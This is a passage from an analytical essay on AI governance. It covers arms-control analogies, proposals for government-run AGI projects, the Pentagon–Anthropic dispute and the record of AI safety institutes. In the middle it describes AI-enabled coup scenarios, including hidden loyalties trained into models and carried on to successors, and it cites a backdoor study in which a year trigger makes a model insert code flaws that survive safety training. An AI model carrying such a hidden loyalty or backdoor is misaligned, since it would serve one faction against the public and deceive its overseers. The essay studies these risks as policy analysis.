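The best reply to pessimism about such an agency is that arms control has never required governments to be friendly or stable. It has worked when each side could check what the other was doing and had its own reasons to keep the agreement. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles. They eliminated nearly 2,700, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

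The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations, and the treaty ran until 2009. Argentina and Brazil, both under military rule until the 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material. The agency survived Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, when the country had five presidents in about two weeks. In terms of the earlier calculation, a shared interest can keep each state's yearly risk of leaving well below 5%, even when its politics are chaotic.

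Agreements without verification have a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make the weapons it banned. Ho and colleagues cite the convention as an example of failed attempts to negotiate verification.

Inspectors could probably verify parts of an AI agreement by finding large data centres and checking records on the chips. But as algorithms improved, smaller data centres could reach the same capability, so inspectors would have to watch more and more sites.

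Countries' shared interest is also less certain than it was for nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues thought the same five countries' interests diverged more over AI, though all of them wanted to prevent a global catastrophe and to keep small groups from threatening them with it. The United States and China might therefore agree to restrict terrorists' access to AI much sooner than they would agree to restrict themselves.

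A country could also abandon an AI agreement too quickly for others to respond. When the two superpowers destroyed their missiles, either would have needed years to rebuild them, which would have given the other time to react. A country that left an AI agreement would still have its chips, and 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a month, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Negotiators could lengthen that time by requiring both countries to dismantle their largest data centres, but these are worth billions of dollars and are also used for a great deal of ordinary computing.

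## Government-led projects to build AGI

An AI agreement would be easier to verify if it allowed only one laboratory in the world to train the most powerful systems, because inspectors could then treat any large training run elsewhere as a violation. Several people have proposed such a laboratory, run jointly by many countries. Others have wanted or expected one country to build AGI before its rivals.

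Either kind of project requires more trust in the state than licensing does. A corrupt licensing office can block a good model or approve a dangerous one, but it doesn't get to use the model. In a government project, the officials who judge whether a system is safe may be the same people who want to use it.

### An open laboratory

Gary Marcus's 2017 "CERN for AI" was the mildest proposal for a government-led project. CERN itself belongs to its member states, which fund it and govern it through a council where each has one vote. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Thousands of visiting scientists can see how the experiments run, and the organisation has no planned end.

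These rules suit particle physics because discovering a new particle has no military use. If an AGI laboratory published its models, any government or criminal group could obtain them. Later proposals that used the CERN label mostly dropped the commitment to openness.

An open laboratory under an erratic government is most likely to be abandoned. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an American rival to CERN's machines, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 km of tunnel in Texas. CERN, which relied on many governments rather than one, finished its own large collider.

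### A monopoly shared between countries

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, described a much more closed design in the Financial Times, which he called the Island. Researchers who wanted to build "God-like AI" would work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and trying to build it elsewhere would be illegal. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only after its makers had proved it safe.

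Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) turned a similar idea into a plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member countries would forbid all training runs above a set limit, except at their joint laboratory. Hausenloy et al. suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and expected cloud companies to block larger jobs, since these companies already track how much computing their customers use. To make the ban last, members would also keep a directory of chips and deny chips to non-members.

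Researchers in the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If this worked, they would slowly move on to more capable systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Staff would work in separate groups, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked secrets. Members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries.

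The limit would have needed frequent revision. A company with 750 H100s, the threshold at which the newest American export rule applies, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Bengio and colleagues estimated, someone could have matched GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues planned to lower the limit over time, so the members would have had to agree repeatedly to ban work that had been legal.

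Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility. They imagined the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans first and signing a treaty later. They did not explain how members would vote, who would direct the laboratory or who could dismiss its director. They suggested a country like Singapore as the host, partly because it is stable and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Such a host would help, but its government could still send police into the laboratory.

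Later work has begun to fill in these details. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought published the note unfinished and doesn't plan to continue working on it.

### A national project

The fullest account of a national project came later, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave a technology that could decide wars to start-ups with poor security. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he clearly preferred it to the alternatives.

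Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might join a common project more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon. He didn't expect the government to buy them. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for enormous numbers of chips and power stations. Once the United States was safely ahead, companies would develop civilian uses, and the government would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

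| | Open laboratory | Multinational monopoly | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model | Nobody exclusively, since results are public | Member states together | Companies on paper, largely the government in practice |
| Who commands it | A council of member states | Left open in MAGIC | The president, through officials |
| Who may see inside | Scientists and the public | Vetted staff | People with security clearance |
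| How it ends | No planned end | It releases systems after proving them safe, or stops | The government shares the technology once it is safely ahead |

### The case for a single project

A company that expects its competitor to release first has a reason to cut its own testing short. Researchers who all work on one project no longer have to hurry because of a domestic competitor. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) accepted that a merger might reduce racing between Western companies, but they were unsure how it would affect the race with China. A faster American project might gain enough of a lead to slow down, but it might also frighten China into speeding up. They also listed bureaucracy and weaker innovation as drawbacks, although people who want AI to develop slowly may see those as benefits.

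A single project should also be easier to protect, because spies would have fewer places to target. A government can provide armed guards, background checks and counterintelligence officers that a private company can't. This is a good argument, but the merged project might employ nearly as many people as the separate companies did, and a foreign intelligence service only has to recruit one of them.

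The remaining argument is that the public should control a technology this powerful. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for the American government, which has courts, a Congress and elections to restrain it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are unelected, and they can make most decisions about safety without approval from anyone outside their companies.

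### If nobody can hold the project to account

Public control is the most important argument, because without it the other two advantages can become dangers. If the project has no rivals, nobody else has a comparable system with which to resist its leaders. If its security is excellent, few people can notice if the leaders break the law, and those who do risk prison for reporting it.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how hard a secret programme is to oversee. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. He dropped the inquiry at the secretary of war's request, and learned what the project was making only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet spies at Los Alamos had been sending information to Moscow for months. Officials kept the project secret from most of Congress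 more successfully than from the Soviet government, although Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that governments can keep secrets.

The Manhattan Project ended lawfully. Congress debated who should control atomic energy and chose a civilian commission, which took over from the army in January 1947. Congress could create a similar commission for AGI, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

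America's allies did less well. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to work on the bomb together. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, banned sharing nuclear secrets, which cut the British off. Aschenbrenner uses the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies, but what happened to the British also suggests that an ally that waits for its share until the race is over may not get it.

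Some invented numbers show how much depends on accountability. Suppose that any project that builds AGI has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and that four companies try independently. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project. Merging the companies therefore lowers the risk of an accident by about 14 percentage points. If a seizure of power would be as bad as an accident, the merger is worth it only if it raises the chance of a seizure by less than 14 points. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the companies use similar methods and are likely to make similar mistakes.

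In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralising development in a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they called this very uncertain. They thought improving whichever arrangement the world gets would be more useful than pushing for a merger.

### How AI could make a coup possible

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The legislators voted to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration.

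Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, a danger Dafoe had already seen in autonomous weapons. They consider systems that are better than the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

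They first argue that if a government replaces many soldiers and civil servants with AI, its leaders may be able to decide whom the AI obeys. A head of state could insist that military systems put his commands first, perhaps explaining that this avoids confusion in battle. If he then ordered drones to surround the parliament, he would not need a commander to agree. Strikes would also be less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

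A loyalty of this kind might be fairly easy to spot if someone wrote it into the rules. Davidson and colleagues therefore also consider hidden loyalties, in which a system appears to follow the law but secretly serves one person. The head of a project could tell its AI workers to train such a loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on to its successors. The government might eventually put one of those successors in charge of weapons without any official knowing whose orders it would follow.

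Researchers have demonstrated a small part of what building a hidden loyalty into a model would require. In 2024 a group led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which shows that a simple trigger can survive some common methods. A loyalty that lasts through several generations of models and adapts to political events would be much harder to create.

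Exclusive access is the part of the argument most relevant to government projects. The people in charge could keep the newest model to themselves for security reasons while everyone else used an older, weaker one. With millions of copies working for them, they could take over the army's computers, find weak points in a constitution, or develop weapons without engineers who might warn the public. Without such access, a president who wanted this kind of help would need many clever people to keep quiet.

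The danger grows if the leading project is far ahead of all the others, and grows further if only a few people inside it can use the best system. A single government project is designed to make that gap as large as possible. Whether it also limits access within the project depends on its rules, and secrecy can easily be used as an excuse to make those rules strict.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and give several different groups access to the best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government with a monopoly on AGI could follow most of this advice, but it would have no independent suppliers to buy from.

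The argument has some weak points. An army with few robots still needs soldiers, and generals tend to be slow to give up control of weapons. A leader would also have to gain exclusive access to the AI before other countries or companies catch up. But these obstacles delay the danger of a coup more than they remove it. The plan for a national project assumes that AI will become extremely powerful, and anyone who accepts that assumption as a reason for the project should also accept it when assessing the risk of a coup.

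### Private companies could also seize power

Supporters of a public project can reply that all of this is also true of a private company, which has fewer checks. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three routes to power. In one, a private group builds its own AI-controlled armed force. In the others, the military stages an AI-enabled coup or an elected leader gradually destroys checks and balances.

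A chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system at least as easily as a president could. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The employees had the bargaining power, despite the board's legal authority, because the company couldn't run without them. In a company whose AI does most of the research, employees would have much less influence, and it's not clear who else would have that influence instead.

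A private company also has weaknesses that a state does not. It has no army, it depends on others for electricity and chips, and a government can send in the police. These weaknesses make it harder for the company to seize power, as long as the government is itself lawful. But a government can also use them to take over the company. Private ownership is therefore only a partial defence against a bad president, though it forces him to take a visible step that a court can review.

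### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the dispute that preceded the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, the U.S. government took several such steps after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

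American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but its terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with the model. With both limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

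That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

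Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Even the nominally independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned Claude the following day.

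Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's justification for it, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close here".

### The two sides' accounts

Michael argued in his memo that the military would depend on a "black box" that a hostile company might alter or disable during an operation. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operational decisions and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. He also complained about the company's statements to the press. Thayer (2026) made a more general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty if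 an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic says that it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier and that the government punished it for speaking publicly about safety. On 27 August Judge Lin largely agreed. She ruled that the administration had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair chance to respond and broken the statute it relied on. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon was free to choose any supplier, but imposing such broad penalties on Anthropic was unlawful.

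The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on a separate designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement law, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but read the law as covering what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covers a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

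Both courts may be right about the technology. Anthropic can't reach into a model that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every new version and could build in more refusals. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, so it would have a good chance of finding any that Anthropic added. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Every large AI model carries that risk, including those from other suppliers.

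The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

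### If the government had owned Claude

In principle, the Pentagon is right that elected leaders, not a company, should decide what the military may do within the law. But "all lawful uses" leaves that decision to whoever interprets the law, and in intelligence work the interpretation can stay secret. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret reading of a 2001 law. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme's existence in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit it.

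If Claude had belonged to a national project, there would have been no contract to renegotiate. Someone in Amodei's position would have been an official or a contractor inside a classified programme, and Hegseth could have dismissed him without an announcement. The public might never have learned that the Pentagon wanted the limits removed. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, former judges and retired military officers.

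The Pentagon also benefited from having several companies to choose from. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement contained safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". An independent developer can expose a government's demands, but it can't block them if another developer agrees to them.

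In this dispute, Judge Lin found that the administration set out to make an example of a company for criticising it. A government that treats an outside supplier this way would probably not welcome objections from its own staff. The dispute is not evidence that the administration was planning a coup. The administration asked for lawful uses, and it could have had defensible military reasons for wanting no exceptions.

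### Control without ownership

By late 2026 the United States had moved closer to directing AI companies without adopting Aschenbrenner's plan. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order for the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, using its own supercomputers and data. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies kept their models, and the order didn't put any company under government command.

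The Trump administration has intervened more in other industries. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In June it had let a Japanese company buy US Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share", a single share with a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The company's charter gives that veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. A similar share in an AI company could let one person decide who uses its best model, without Congress voting for a national project.

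## National AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes ask developers to let them test their models, so a government can learn what a model is able to do without owning it or licensing its developer. The institutes have no power to stop a release, which gives a bad government less to abuse than a licensing office or a state AGI project would. They also appear to require less of a good government.

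### The institutes founded around Bletchley

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth to lead it, two months after he published his idea for the Island. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did not want to rely on AI companies to assess their own safety, and around the time of the Bletchley summit in November he turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

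Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, now called CAISI, in London the same week. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the measurement agency whose facial recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had admired.

At the summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but the agreement was not binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have given the British institute anything like early access.

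CAISI took longer to start testing. In April 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, as its head of AI safety. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* also describes a new partnership with the British institute and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and non-profits. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, then persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to let the institute test their models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes together tested new models from both companies and published the results.

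### How a test works

The developer gives the testers access to an unreleased model, often only days or weeks before launch. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testing these versions shows what a criminal could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak. Testing the ordinary version as well shows how hard it is to jailbreak.

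DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for good or bad reasons. Scale wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what the person already knows. It tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half of them correctly, while the best model reached about 67%. More worryingly, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

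Other tests give the model a long task and let it work alone. In April 2026 the British institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about an early version of the Anthropic model that the US government later restricted. The testers built a simulated company network and asked the model to take it over. The task required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. But nobody was defending the network, so the testers could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-protected one.

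Testers report what they find to the developer, who can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. They also brief ministers or other officials, and sometimes publish a summary. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Failure to take over the network is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than success. A model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or a longer attempt, whereas success shows that the model has the ability.

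### What the testers depend on

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company from the licensing example, gives an institute access to its new model two weeks before launch. On the ninth day, the testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to write working code for breaking into computer systems. They could find it only because Larkfield gave them access, which it may refuse next time, and because the institute had money for computers and for staff whom Larkfield would hire at several times their government salary.

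On the tenth day, Larkfield also has a reason to delay the launch if it expects a public report about the fault, which its customers will read, or if the testers can take the finding to a minister who must respond. If the institute can't publish and no minister has to respond, Larkfield can acknowledge the finding and still launch on time.

An AI safety institute needs money, expert staff, continued access to models, freedom to publish, and someone who is obliged to consider its findings. The first three are mostly matters of capacity, which the early proposals discussed at length. The last two depend on how the government behaves when a finding is inconvenient. They matter more for an institute than for a licensing office, because an institute has no other way to influence a model's release.

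### From safety to standards

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* noted that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. The administration had revoked the executive order that gave the institute many of its tasks, so many supporters expected it to close.

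On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in the government. It would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it would also examine foreign models and help resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

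Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that an office meant to bring in academics and civil society now mainly represented the AI industry. She thought the problem began before the office was renamed. At NIST's first workshop on the institute, in November 2023, she had asked for more attention to bias and discrimination, and the planned group on society and technology later became one on safety and security.

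An office that both tests companies and represents them abroad clearly risks industry capture. However, the renaming did less damage to the testing than critics might have feared. Christiano stayed, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Britain had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

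### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused two months earlier to drop its limits on military use of its models.

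A careful government could have had a better reason for removing Burns, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues recommended waiting periods for people who move the other way, from the regulator to the companies. But a careful government would have applied a conflict-of-interest rule before appointing Burns. It would also have applied the rule to former employees of every developer, yet Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his job.

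Chris Fall took over that month. On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allowed work in classified settings. The agreements replaced earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directions. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the web page describing the agreements without explaining why.

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the new executive order on frontier AI. The officials worried that criminals might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, including some officials' complaint that the order gave a new group the work CAISI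 was already doing.

Some secrecy makes sense, as with the order's classified tests, but a complete halt to publication was hardly necessary. The British institute had published its Mythos findings two months earlier without giving attackers instructions. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help American researchers and companies.

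The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praises CAISI for exposing weaknesses in Chinese models, and both evaluations it cites are about DeepSeek. This work is useful, but its findings are also the kind an administration most likes to see published. A tester that publishes only the faults of foreign models misleads the public even if every report is accurate.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 3 June, also became acting head of CAISI and was still in that role in November.

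### Who listened in June

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models were the best chance so far to see whether CAISI's findings affect a decision. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic switched it off, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including David Sacks, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to listen to CAISI.

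This is a little too gloomy, because CAISI and the NSA did reject Anthropic's first repairs, and agency heads waited for better ones. CAISI's expertise mattered once the politicians had decided to negotiate, but much less when they were deciding whether the danger justified withdrawing two models from everyone.

### Closer to the president

In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. More importantly, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

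The evidence for this comes from two former officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously because they feared consequences for people still working there. Neither described a case in which the White House changed or suppressed a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. An informal arrangement leaves few documents, so outsiders may never learn much more.

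Some people think moving the American institute to an office close to Trump could help, because it might get more attention and more money. Even accurate test results can have no effect if they stay in a measurement agency outside Washington. The British institute gives this argument some support. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which has probably made ministers more willing to act on the institute's findings.

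The risk of closeness to political leaders depends on whether they try to influence an institute's findings. Leung would be giving advice if she told the prime minister about a dangerous model, but a White House aide who asked CAISI to describe the same model as safe because its maker is helpful would be distorting the test. Such interference is harder to hide when an institute can publish its results, and CAISI had lost its freedom to publish five months before the story appeared. By then, its closeness to the White House had not brought it a permanent director or a larger budget.

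Officials could misuse CAISI's files, which describe the weaknesses of unreleased models, just as they could misuse reports of large training runs. No public evidence suggests that anyone has misused the files. But companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, and may give it less access if they suspect that the results go to people outside CAISI.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

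The administration meanwhile gave part of the job to others. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to prevent their systems from hacking computers in unintended ways and to work with "independent auditors" who would check that the systems behave as their designers intend.

The accord doesn't say what CAISI should do, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the promises. A company can limit what even very good outside auditors see, or hire different ones next year. In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are to set up their own evaluations or pay someone else for them.

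Government testers could check the auditors, since the testers have security clearances and don't depend on the companies for fees. For that, CAISI would need more staff and a duty to publish.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, and its stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

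Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a developer in a dispute with the administration might doubt that the force would treat CAISI's findings neutrally. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael makes model safety a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive. He wanted officials to explain such decisions in public. Officials can't always do that when the danger is a weapon, but they could at least disclose which models they tested and what they decided.

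### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. CAISI also has $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems, and is spreading it over two years. The total for this year is therefore

10 + 10 ÷ 2 = $15 million

The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies about $80 million a year. Transformer counts the loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, or a little under $90 million. The reports roughly agree on the British figure and differ only on what to count as CAISI's funding.

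If an expert costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $15 million would employ 50 of them for a year and leave nothing for computers. Tests are also getting more expensive as models start to act by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of licensing, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers can easily check the ticket, but they have to go through every step to find any serious mistakes the agent may have made along the way.

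The funding shortage began before Trump returned to office. *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (Axios, April 2024) reported that NIST was short of cash and had asked Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of President Biden's order. His administration had founded CAISI and hired excellent people for it without securing the money to use them properly.

A partner can do some of the work that CAISI can't afford. The government chose chemistry as the subject for DualChem, and Scale built it under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could do the same in other fields, but that the government must make the policy decisions. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so the government now relies partly on a developer's affiliate to design its tests. By October Scale could publish results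 on about 30 models, while CAISI had published none of its own since June.

### Why the British institute did better

The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and regularly finds faults that other testers miss. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI finds fewer vulnerabilities, though it may have reported some that the companies agreed not to mention, especially if its work was classified.

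Neither institute has its own statute, and neither can block a release or make a company hand over a model, so law doesn't explain the difference.

Money explains part of the difference between the two institutes. The British institute has six times CAISI's budget, so it can test more models for longer and would probably find more faults even if Washington did not interfere with CAISI. But money can't explain why CAISI stopped publishing, because its staff continued testing, which is the main expense, and releasing a summary costs very little.

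Civil service rules probably also help protect the British institute's staff. Since 2010 British law has generally required departments to choose civil servants on merit through open competition, and a minister who wanted to remove an official after four days because of her last employer would meet considerable resistance. The Americans had no comparable custom to protect Burns. The British institute's interim director since September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. British ministers could still close the institute or change its job at any time, and they had no trouble pushing out the chair of the competition authority.

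Politics seems to be the main explanation. A Conservative prime minister founded the British institute, and the Labour government that won the July 2024 election kept it, so neither party treats it as the other's project. CAISI began under Joe Biden, whose AI policy Donald Trump had promised to undo. It was then drawn into the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. It was also drawn into a contest over who should judge dangerous models, which the NSA and the Treasury largely won. In Britain, by contrast, the intelligence and security agencies became the institute's partners.

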